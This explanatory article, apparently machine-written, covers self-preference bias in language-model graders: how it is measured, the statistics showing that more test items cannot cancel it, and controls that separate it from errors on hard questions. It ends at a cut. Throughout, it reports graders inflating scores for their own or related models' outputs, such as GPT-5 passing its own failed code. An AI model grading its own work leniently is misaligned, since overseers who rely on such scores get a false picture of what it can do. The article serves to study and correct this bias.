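# Why a Language Model Should Not Grade Its Own Outputs, and How Studies Keep the Roles Apart

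## The roles in an evaluation study and the problem with self-grading

To evaluate a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt), researchers give it questions or tasks, collect its outputs and score them. A script can do some of the scoring, such as comparing a multiple-choice answer with a key or running a piece of code to see whether it works. Essays, summaries and medical advice have no answer key, so a reader has to judge how good they are, and that reader is now often another language model.

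A grader is a language model that scores or compares outputs. The subject model is the model whose outputs are being evaluated. Researchers also call a grader an "LLM-as-a-judge" or an "autograder"; *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses both names. A script puts the question, the output and some marking instructions into a prompt, sends it to the grader, and extracts the verdict from the reply. Nothing in this process prevents a team from using the same model, or two closely related models, as subject and grader.

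### Why graders displaced human raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic methods fail on open-ended text. Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an output shares with a reference answer, which is little use when a question has many good answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) proposed using a strong language model in place of human raters and tested how well its judgments matched theirs. Excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Including ties, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

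*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared a GPT-4.1 grader with three non-experts on each test, taking expert scores as the truth. On school essays, the grader's average error was about 3 percentage points lower than theirs. On biology answers, the difference was not statistically significant. The grader took less than a thousandth as much time and money. Three people is a tiny sample, but the savings are so large that they would remain substantial even if the estimate were well off.

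Researchers have quickly adopted model graders. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, surveyed 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% used a grader before 2023, against 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked a grader against human verdicts. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found a steeper fall in human evaluation among papers on longer texts. At ACL, a leading conference on language processing, the share of such papers with human evaluation fell from 66% (192 of 289) in 2023 to 44% (351 of 806) in 2025.

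### Three ways to grade

In pairwise grading, the grader sees two outputs for the same question and chooses the better one or declares a tie. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explains that it cannot see the objects around the user before listing some, while GPT-3.5-Turbo just gives a list. The human rater preferred the plain list, but GPT-4, acting as grader, chose its own answer. Both answers are good, so the choice depends on taste, and this is where a grader's bias can affect the verdict most. The number of comparisons also grows quickly as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs.

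Direct grading gives one output a score on a scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a sample prompt for rating a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the number. Dev and colleagues used school essays scored from 1 to 6. Direct grading takes less work than comparing every pair, but absolute scores tend to shift when a team changes the grader, so a 7 from one grader may not equal a 7 from another.

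Rubric grading breaks the judgement into yes-or-no criteria. In IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions, one criterion is that the answer contains no commas. HealthBench, a test of medical chat, has 48,562 criteria spread over 5,000 conversations. Some criteria are negative, so an output loses points for meeting them. Many authors also use "rubric" for a written description of each level on a scale, but grading with one is still direct grading. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that models can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are narrow, distorting HealthBench scores by up to 10 points.

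### Who does what in a study

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, divides an evaluation into three stages: choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division into five roles is more useful for deciding who may do which job. A language model can now fill any of these roles.

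- Writing the test items, along with the marking scheme. Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of their MT-Bench test by hand. Dev and colleagues gave part of the preparation to models: OpenAI's o4-mini split human-written marking schemes into smaller criteria, and GPT-4.1 composed practice answers for tuning the graders.
- Answering the items. This is the subject model's job by definition, though a second model may help by refining the prompts.
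- Grading the answers.
- Analysing the scores, which includes reading transcripts, spotting faulty runs and sorting errors into kinds. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends model-based scanners that search transcripts for cheating, provided that people check a sample of what the scanners flag. Both surveys of the literature above relied on models for this role too. Yang and colleagues had three models extract data from 14,171 papers and a fourth correct the result.
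- Writing the report. A model that drafts the abstract also influences which result goes into it, and how strongly the sentence puts it.

Suppose a team wants to know whether model A or model B gives better answers. It asks both the same questions and has a third model, from the same developer and series as A, grade each pair of answers. After calculating the win rates, the team uses A to draft the paper. Nobody on the team has a stake in A. They use the developer's models because they already have an account, and they choose this grader for its good reputation.

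A's side fills two roles in this study, the grader and the drafting model. The grader can change the scores, while the drafting model can change only what readers learn about them. Grading is the more serious concern because careful writing can't correct a wrong score.

### Lineage and contamination

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways two models can be related. They may be the same model. One may inherit from the other, which means its developer made it by training the other model further or by training it on the other's outputs. Or they may belong to the same family, as different versions or sizes in one developer's series, which usually share a design and much of their training data. The grader in the example belongs to the same family as A.

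Inheritance is the hardest of these to detect from outside, since most developers do not disclose their training data. If B's developer had trained B on text from A's family, the grader would be related to both sides and the team could not know. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree. How to measure that degree is an open question, so in practice "unrelated" means "with no known relation".

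Self-preference is a grader's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, and family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models. A strong model that prefers its own answer because the answer is better does not show self-preference, and neither does a lenient grader that overrates every model's answers. To distinguish these cases, a study needs a reference label, which is a verdict from outside the grader that stands in for the truth, such as a human rating, the result of a test that runs the code, or the vote of a panel of unrelated models.

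Self-evaluation contamination is the wider fault, in which a result is distorted because the subject model, or a relative of it, also did the grading or other work that shapes the score. It is easily confused with benchmark contamination, in which test items leak into a model's training data and the model scores better than it would on unseen questions. Evaluators can reduce benchmark contamination by keeping the questions private, but this does not prevent self-evaluation contamination, because that fault lies in how the model is measured. If the team in the example wrote new questions and showed them to no one, A could not have memorised them, but A's relative would still be grading A's answers. One study can easily have both faults.

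### Why more test items do not help

A language model that grades its own outputs can favor them without any motive, even when the prompt gives no hint of who wrote which answer. This differs from the usual conflict of interest, which people discuss in terms of trust. A judge who owns shares in a company, for example, steps down from its case even when nobody doubts the judge's honesty, because the verdict has to look fair. The model's bias is a measurement error, like a scale that reads two kilos heavy, so mentioning it in a footnote is not enough.

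A grader's errors can be random or biased, and more data reduces only the effect of random errors. Suppose that models A and B are equally good, so A's true win rate is 50%. If an impartial grader gets one verdict in ten wrong, then in every hundred comparisons A gains, on average, 5 wins that B should have had and loses 5 that it should have had itself, so its expected win rate stays at 50%. Now suppose that the grader errs only in A's favour, giving A one in ten of the comparisons that B should have won. A then gains an average of 5 wins per hundred comparisons and loses none, which raises its expected win rate to 55%.

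With *n* independent comparisons and no ties, the standard error of the measured win rate is √(0.55 × 0.45 / *n*). It measures the random variation that comes from the choice of questions, and it falls towards zero as *n* grows. The 5-point bias does not depend on *n*. The table gives the 95% confidence interval around a measured rate of 55%, and the chance that an ordinary significance test wrongly shows a difference between the two models.

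| Comparisons | 95% interval for A's win rate | Chance of a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% to 64.8% | 17% |
| 400 | 50.1% to 59.9% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 51.9% to 58.1% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 54.0% to 56.0% | over 99.9% |

With an impartial grader, the last column would be 5% in every row. With the biased grader, the small study's interval is wide enough to contain the true value, but the large study's interval is narrow and misses it. The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance, 0.05² + 0.2475/*n*, and the two terms are equal at about 100 comparisons. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from the grader, and paying for more questions mainly narrows the interval around the wrong value. The bias can also reverse the ranking. If A truly won 47% of comparisons, a 5-point bonus would put it ahead with 52%.

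Using the same grader and the same instructions for both models makes the grading consistent, and the International Network recommends it because scores from different graders are hard to compare. It does not make the grading neutral, since a grader that leans towards A does so on every item. Running each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped does not solve this problem either. Researchers do this to cancel some graders' preference for whichever answer comes first. Swapping changes the position of A's answer but not its style, so a grader that favours that style can still favour A in both runs.

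A good record of agreement with people gives only limited protection against a biased grader. A grader that matches human verdicts on 85 comparisons in a hundred differs on 15, and if 10 of those go to A and 5 to B, A still gets the 5-point bonus. It also matters whose work the grader was marking when its agreement with people was measured. In the two tests where Dev and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, the answers came from schoolchildren and from a model by the French developer Mistral. GPT-4.1 was never marking its own work, so its good results are no evidence of how it would mark itself.

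Self-grading distorts a comparison only when the grader treats the two sides differently. If the team were comparing two versions of A that were equally close to the grader, much of the favour might cancel out, though not necessarily all of it.

### The first report of the problem, in 2023

The paper that popularised the method also raised this worry. Zheng and colleagues tested three graders that have long since been superseded, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1. Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and the researchers compared the win rates each grader produced with those from 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that a grader favours its own answers.

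GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the other two also favoured some models besides themselves. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias", so the 10% and 25% figures were not the first proof of it. Later authors have kept the idea but mostly changed the name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) treats self-enhancement bias and self-preference as the same thing.

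Zheng and colleagues also explained that the effect of authorship was hard to isolate because a researcher would have to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Later work used an independent measure of quality instead. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine graders' verdicts with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 outputs and found that some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored their own outputs too high.

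## Testing whether a grader favours its own outputs

Suppose a model grades a hundred pairs of answers, each containing one of its own, and chooses its own answer 70 times. The model may be biased, it may simply write good answers, or it may be guessing on questions that are too hard for it. Researchers have developed several tests to distinguish these explanations, and the stricter tests need more data.

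### The raw self-win rate

The easiest measure is the self-win rate, the share of pairwise comparisons in which the grader chooses its own answer. This rate does not separate bias from merit, because a model that writes better answers than its opponent should win more than half the time.

The raw rate at which a model prefers its own answers can even suggest that the wrong model is biased. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B answer the same everyday requests and then grade each other's answers against their own. Qwen gave itself a win rate of 52.3% and Llama gave itself 50.0%, which would suggest that only Qwen slightly favours itself. A panel of three unrelated models gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%, so compared with the panel, Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5.

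Models that are better at a task also choose their own answers more often. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 graders compare their own answers with those of the same seven opponents on mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The correlations between skill and self-win rate ranged from 0.77 to 0.82. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of the mathematics comparisons. When it did so and exactly one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time.

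### Adding reference labels

Chen, Wei and colleagues took their reference labels from tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and short Python exercises from MBPP+, whose solutions a script can run. They kept the pairs of answers in which one was right and the other wrong. The grader judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and they counted the result as a tie if it chose a different winner each time.

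In pairs where only the grader's own answer was wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still chose it in 86% of cases in mathematics, 73% in MMLU and 63% in programming. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the rates were 33%, 30% and 44%. Strong models were mostly right to prefer their own answers, but when those answers were wrong, they tended to choose them more often than weaker models did.

The 86% is less reliable than it looks because it averages the rates for seven opponents equally, and some of those rates probably come from very few problems. The rate was about 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, and 100% against each of the five weaker opponents. A large model rarely fails a problem that a far smaller one solves, so there were probably only a few such problems behind each 100%.

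For open-ended writing, Chen, Wang and colleagues used the majority verdict of a panel of three models from other developers (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a "gold" judgement. Their DBG score is the win rate a grader gives its own outputs minus the win rate the panel gives them. In the example above, Llama's score is +4.5 points and Qwen's is −2.2.

The DBG score is based on a simple model of choice. In this model, *δ* is how much better the grader's answer is than its opponent's, and *b* is the grader's bias towards its own answer. The grader chooses its own answer with probability σ(*δ* + *b*), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased grader would choose it with probability σ(*δ*). The DBG score is the average of σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*) over all the questions.

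The same bias produces a smaller DBG score when one side's answers are much better. With *b* = 0.4, the score is 9.9 points if the two answers are equally good (*δ* = 0), but only 1.5 points if the grader's answer is far better (*δ* = 3). The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself 93.0%, against a gold figure of 92.4%. The 0.6-point gap is weak evidence of how biased it is, because the gold figure left little room for a higher score. DBG scores are therefore comparable only between graders whose opponents are similarly strong relative to them.

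The gold panel is also fallible. On 100 requests answered by two Llama models, the larger model's win rate was similar whether judged by the panel (66%) or by human annotators (63%), but the panel and the humans chose the same winner on only 74 requests.

A more serious problem is that reference labels don't show whether a grader is biased or just unable to judge. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has only half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B. It might strongly favour its own answers, but it might also be guessing. A grader that guesses at random picks its own answer 50% of the time, so if it deserved to win 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points.

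### Unearned wins and missed wins

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these two explanations. They begin by splitting the grader's mistakes into two kinds, using four quantities for a grader that compares its own answers with an opponent's:

- Acc is the share of comparisons in which the grader's own answer really is the better one, according to the reference labels.
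- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the grader votes for its own answer when that answer is better.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its own answer is worse.
- Bias is the win rate the grader gives itself minus Acc, the win rate it deserves.

The win rate that the grader gives itself is Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP. Subtracting Acc and rearranging gives

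Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of comparisons that the grader wrongly awards to itself, and the second is the share that it should have won but awarded to the other output. Suppose that Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9. In a hundred comparisons, the grader awards itself 54 of the 60 it should win and 16 of the 40 it should lose. Its total is 70 instead of 60, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

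The two terms can cancel. If Acc is 0.5, ILSP is 0.2 and LSP is 0.8, the grader misjudges a fifth of all pairs but its bias is zero. Any net figure, including the DBG score, has this weakness, which is why Roytburg and colleagues focus on ILSP.

### Comparing with another model's losing answer

An ILSP of 0.4 is not by itself evidence of self-preference, because all the comparisons behind it involve questions on which the grader itself did badly. A model that cannot solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, so it might have voted for a bad answer no matter who wrote it.

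Roytburg and colleagues test for self-preference by taking a question on which the grader's answer lost to an opponent's and recording the probability that the grader votes for its own answer. They then replace that answer with one from another model that lost to the same opponent on the same question, and record the probability that the grader votes for the replacement. If several other models lost, they average over them. The question is just as hard in this control, but neither answer is the grader's own. They measure self-preference as the first probability minus the second.

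In the worked example, suppose the grader votes for other models' losing answers with probability 0.35. The excess for its own answers is then 0.05. Of the 16 unearned wins, 14 would have gone to any similar answer, and only 2 depend on who wrote the answer.

The researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, including both by Chen and colleagues. The table shows some of the results. The rate for other models' answers is the grader's rate for its own answers minus the excess.

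| Grader | Task | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for others' losing answers | Excess, in points | Losing answers | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reading comprehension | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 | 2,341 | No |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 | No |
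| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 | 2,146 | Yes |

Qwen2.5-0.5B has a DBG score of 41.7, but it is guessing, since it votes for losing answers half the time whether or not it wrote them. Llama-3.3-70B shows no self-preference in mathematics but a great deal on factual questions. The bias therefore depends on the task as well as the grader, and a team can't rely on a single measurement for each model.

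Two headline figures from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* are easy to misread because the descriptions of them conflict. According to the abstract, 51% of earlier "examples" remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which seems to mean that the surviving results contain most of the bias. The introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the grader's uncertainty. According to the lay summary on the conference page, 89.6% of reported instances show no true self-preference.

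The full results support the introduction. They cover 54 combinations of grader and task, of which 28 (52%) show a significant excess over the control, so each "example" is a whole experiment. The 89.6% matches the average relative fall in ILSP after subtracting the control, if four results on news summaries are left out. For example, if a grader votes for its own losing answers 50% of the time and the excess is 5 points, the fall is 90%. Some falls exceed 100% because the excess is negative, and capping them at 100% lowers the average to about 85%. On average, then, most of a grader's votes for its own bad answers would have gone to a bad answer from any source, but this does not mean that nine in ten reports of self-preference were false.

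The count of significant results could overstate or understate how common bias is. With 54 tests at the 5% level, two or three would come out significant by luck even if no grader were biased. But Qwen2.5-7B's excess of 9.4 points in mathematics narrowly missed significance, and 29 wrong answers are too few to rule out a real effect.

The control ensures that both answers lost to the same opponent, but one may have lost by much more than the other. This could explain the study's oddest results, in which GPT-4 voted for its own losing news summaries 49% of the time and for other models' losing summaries 67% of the time. The other models were newer, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. The reference labels came from GPT-5, which belongs to the same family as GPT-4.

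Roytburg and colleagues tried two ways of matching other models more closely to the grader on the three tasks with checkable answers. One used only models that had given the same wrong answer as the grader, and the other used only the two models closest to it in overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B still had a positive excess with both methods, but its size varied, ranging from 2 to 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B. Several smaller excesses changed sign, so a result of a few points in either direction is not very reliable.

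### Pairs of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to use only pairs of equally good answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 20 models and 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in quarter-point steps, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were at most 0.25 apart. The scoring cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators.

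Each grader compared its own answer with an equally good one, in both orders, and the researchers counted only the cases in which it chose its own answer both times. A fair grader would score below 50% on this measure, because graders often change their choice when the order changes. The researchers therefore measured a baseline using pairs of other models' answers. They picked one answer in each pair as the target in advance and counted how often the grader chose it in both orders. The bias is the grader's rate for its own answers minus this baseline.

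Of the 20 models tested, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 were biased against them, and 3 showed no significant difference. At one end, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. At the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points.

The researchers also checked that the graders could tell good answers from bad ones, using pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart. Seven models chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, and three of those did so only 51% or 52% of the time. Among the 13 competent graders, six favoured their own answers by more than 8 points, four disfavoured them by more than 8 points, and three fell in between.

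The method depends heavily on quality scores from two language models. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.658 (1 would be perfect agreement) and differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold that separates "equal" pairs from unequal ones. Three human experts, who grouped answers by quality, agreed with the classification of 79.8% of the pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. So some of the "equal" pairs contain a better answer, and a grader that chooses it is grading correctly.

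Subtracting the baseline doesn't seem to remove a grader's general preference for a certain length or style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline's target is chosen arbitrarily from two answers, so over many pairs its style is no more attractive than the other answer's. The baseline therefore measures how consistently the grader keeps the same choice when the order changes. If LongCat writes in a style that most graders prefer, its own answers will beat the baseline for that reason alone. A team could test for this by having unrelated graders judge the same pairs and checking whether they choose LongCat's answers as often as LongCat does.

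### Yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models on rubric grading. They measured how often a grader marks a criterion as passed when the output fails it. They then divided this error rate for the grader's own outputs by its average error rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means the grader is equally lenient to both, and a ratio below 1 means it is harsher on its own outputs.

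On IFEval, where a script can check every criterion, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly distinguishable from it. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.47, but it had failed only 32 criteria and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them. The 95% interval for its ratio runs from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with anything from strong self-preference to its opposite.

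The results were stronger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The grader reads a program and judges whether it passes a given test, and the researchers run the program to find the correct answer. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct.

GPT-5 failed only 337 of roughly 5,800 coding tests. When grading its own work, it wrongly passed 128 of those failures, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. But because it gave about 70,000 verdicts, those 128 mistakes affected less than 0.2% of them. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for detecting self-preference in a grader that rarely fails the tests itself.

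The ratio can mislead too, because it gets very large when the error rate for other models is tiny. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two error rates multiplied by the number of tests the model failed, in points of the model's pass rate. This figure leaves out correct programs that the grader wrongly failed.

| Grader | Correct verdicts | Own failures wrongly passed | Others' failures wrongly passed | Ratio | Extra credit, in points |
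|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio, but it gives itself over three times as much extra credit as GPT-5 gives itself, because it fails far more tests. Qwen3-235B seems fair to itself, but it keeps its error rate on failed tests low by also rejecting a lot of correct code, as its 65% accuracy shows. A team should look at the error rates before the ratio.

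A model that programs well may make subtler mistakes than other models, which would be harder for any grader to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, on tests that both had failed. The ratio fell from 20 to 12 against Qwen3-235B and to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5. Test difficulty therefore explains a good part of the original ratio, but far from all of it.

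HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, so the researchers used the majority vote of five graders from different families as the reference. GPT-5 had an error rate of 8.3% on its own outputs and 5.4% on those of unrelated models, a ratio of 1.54. Restricting the comparison to shared failures lowered the ratio only slightly. Several graders were harsher on their own outputs. Llama 4 Maverick had a ratio of 0.71, Llama 4 Scout 0.80 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.90.

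To measure the effect on final scores, the researchers subtracted the reference score from each grader's score for a model, then subtracted the grader's average leniency. By this measure, Gemma 3 4B raised its own score by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 raised its own by 4.6, while Gemma 3 12B lowered its own by 2.1.

The majority vote is an imperfect reference because some of the graders being tested also voted in it, and including a grader or its relatives can hide that grader's bias. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five voters, and its ratio against the original reference was exactly 1.00. When its model family was excluded from the vote, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

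Self-preference also varies with the kind of criterion. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria about emergency referrals and communication with the patient, and slightly stronger for negative criteria. The estimate for communication is too uncertain to show more than the direction of the effect.

### Real bias or poor judgement

Roytburg and colleagues are right that the earlier tests mixed up graders' preference for their own outputs with their errors on hard questions. Their control removes most of the effect those tests measured, and in 21 of the 54 combinations it eliminates or reverses it. They also found that graders were about as uncertain when judging other models' losing answers as when judging their own, which fits the idea that hard questions cause many of the errors.

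Poor judgement does not explain all of the excess, though, which remains significant in more than half of the combinations and sometimes exceeds 20 points. GPT-5 was also far more lenient to its own programs than to others that had failed the same tests. However, two programs can fail a test because of different bugs, and a model is likely to overlook a bug it has just written. Its leniency could then come from repeating a reasoning error more than from favouring its own text. The comparison among models that gave the same wrong answer partly addresses this possibility, but it covers only a few models and the estimates are noisy.

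For a team that wants to know whether a self-graded score is right, the cause of any error matters less than this debate suggests. Suppose models A and B each solve 50 questions that the other gets wrong, and A grades all 100 pairs. A picks the right answer 90% of the time on the questions it solved, and picks at random on the rest. This gives A 45 wins from the first group and 25 from the second, a total of 70 when it deserved 50. The control would show no self-preference, but A's score would still be 20 points too high.

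The error arises because the grader has the same blind spots as the subject model. An unrelated grader also has blind spots, but its guesses favour neither A nor B as long as those blind spots are spread evenly across the questions each failed. So a team should use the uncontrolled bias to decide whether to trust a score, and the controlled excess to find out what went wrong.

### Whether stronger graders are fairer

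Findings seem to conflict on whether larger or stronger models are less biased towards their own outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that larger graders were less biased. Within the Qwen2.5 series, the DBG score, their measure of this bias, fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter one. But Chen, Wei and colleagues found that stronger models stuck to their own wrong answers more often.

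The control resolves much of the conflict. Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from *Beyond the Surface*, so the results below cover the same series of graders and the same opponent, Llama-3.1-70B.

| Size of Qwen2.5 grader | Votes for own losing answer | Votes for others' losing answers | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
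| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

Larger graders make fewer mistakes of both kinds, which is why their net bias falls. But they improve much faster at judging other models' bad answers than at judging their own. The small models have almost no self-preference because they can barely distinguish the answers. On factual questions the excess also rises with size in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but in mathematics the Llama models show no such trend.

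Across developers, Yang, Hu and colleagues found no clear relation between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally accurate graders, but their ratios were 20 and 1.8. A single model's bias can also vary by task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers to everyday requests but was lenient towards its own code. A more capable grader is a good choice for reducing errors overall, but it may still be biased when it grades its own outputs.

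### A test that a team can run

The bias varies so much with the model and the task that a team needs to measure it on its own material, using the exact grader it plans to use. The following procedure combines the reference labels with the control.

1. Choose questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in the planned study. Collect answers from the grader, from one opponent, and from at least three other models by different developers.

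2. Obtain a reference label for every comparison with the opponent. Run the code or check the answer key where possible, and otherwise use human raters who do not know which model wrote what. If a panel of models has to do it, leave out the grader's relatives and those of every model under test.

3. Have the grader compare its own answers with the opponent's, using the prompt from the planned study and no model names. Run each pair in both orders. Record the probability of each vote or, if the developer does not provide probabilities, repeat each comparison several times and take the share of votes.

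4. Calculate Acc, LSP, ILSP and the bias. Report all four, since a bias near zero can hide large errors that cancel.

5. For every question on which the grader's answer lost, substitute each of the other models' answers that also lost to the opponent, and have the grader vote again. Subtract the average of these votes from its vote for its own answer. Repeat this with the winning answers, to see whether the grader recognises other models' good work as readily as its own.

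6. Calculate a 95% interval by resampling whole questions, because several comparisons on one question are not independent. If the differences in step 5 have a standard deviation of 0.4, the team needs about 125 lost questions for an 80% chance of detecting an excess of 10 points, and about 500 for 5 points. A grader that wins 60% of its comparisons must answer 1,250 questions to lose 500.

7. Compare the bias with the difference that the study has to detect. If two models are likely to be 3 points apart and the interval for the bias reaches 4, this grader can't rank them.

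For rubric grading, the team can replace steps 3 to 5 with a count of how often the grader passes a criterion that the output failed. The team should do this for the grader's own outputs and for other models' outputs that failed the same criteria on the same questions, then report both error rates and the number of failures each rate is based on.

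## Why graders favour familiar text and related models

A team that has found a bias needs to know its cause before choosing a remedy. If a grader favours answers that carry its own name, deleting the name may be enough, but that won't help if it favours familiar wording. If the grader makes the same factual errors as the subject model, even rewriting the answers won't remove the bias, because the errors will still be in them. Researchers have found some evidence for each explanation. Most of these causes also operate between related models, so a sibling of the subject model is not an independent grader.

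### Self-recognition

One explanation is that a model prefers its own writing because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, all now old models. Each model summarised news articles. It then saw one of its summaries next to one by another model or a person, with no names attached. It had to pick the better summary in one test and its own summary in the other.

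GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. Both models and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer their own summaries. The researchers had no independent measure of quality, so they compared the scores the models gave themselves. If GPT-4 gives itself 70% against GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 gives itself 60% against GPT-4, the scores add up to more than 100%, so at least one model is overrating itself. The real scores also added up to more than 100%. However, guessing can produce the same result, and Llama 2 reversed its choice in 89% of pairs when the order changed, so its choices depended mostly on the order of the summaries.

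In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further, using summaries of 500 articles, to recognise their own summaries. Both then exceeded 90% accuracy. Across training runs, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

Recognition could correlate with preference without causing it, so the researchers made two checks. They confirmed that the extra training had not simply made the models write better summaries. They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference, which suggests that the link is not specific to training on recognition. But in both the recognition and preference tests, the model chooses between the same two texts, so any feature that attracts it,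 such as length, could influence both answers. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence for a causal link as initial.

Graders can also favour text that they fail to recognise. Li and colleagues trained small "student" models on the outputs of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, then asked each of these three graders to identify its own student's answers. The graders were right 30% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, yet most pairs of graders favoured their own students. The answers did contain traces of their origin, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could identify which of the three students wrote them with 82% accuracy.

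### Familiar wording

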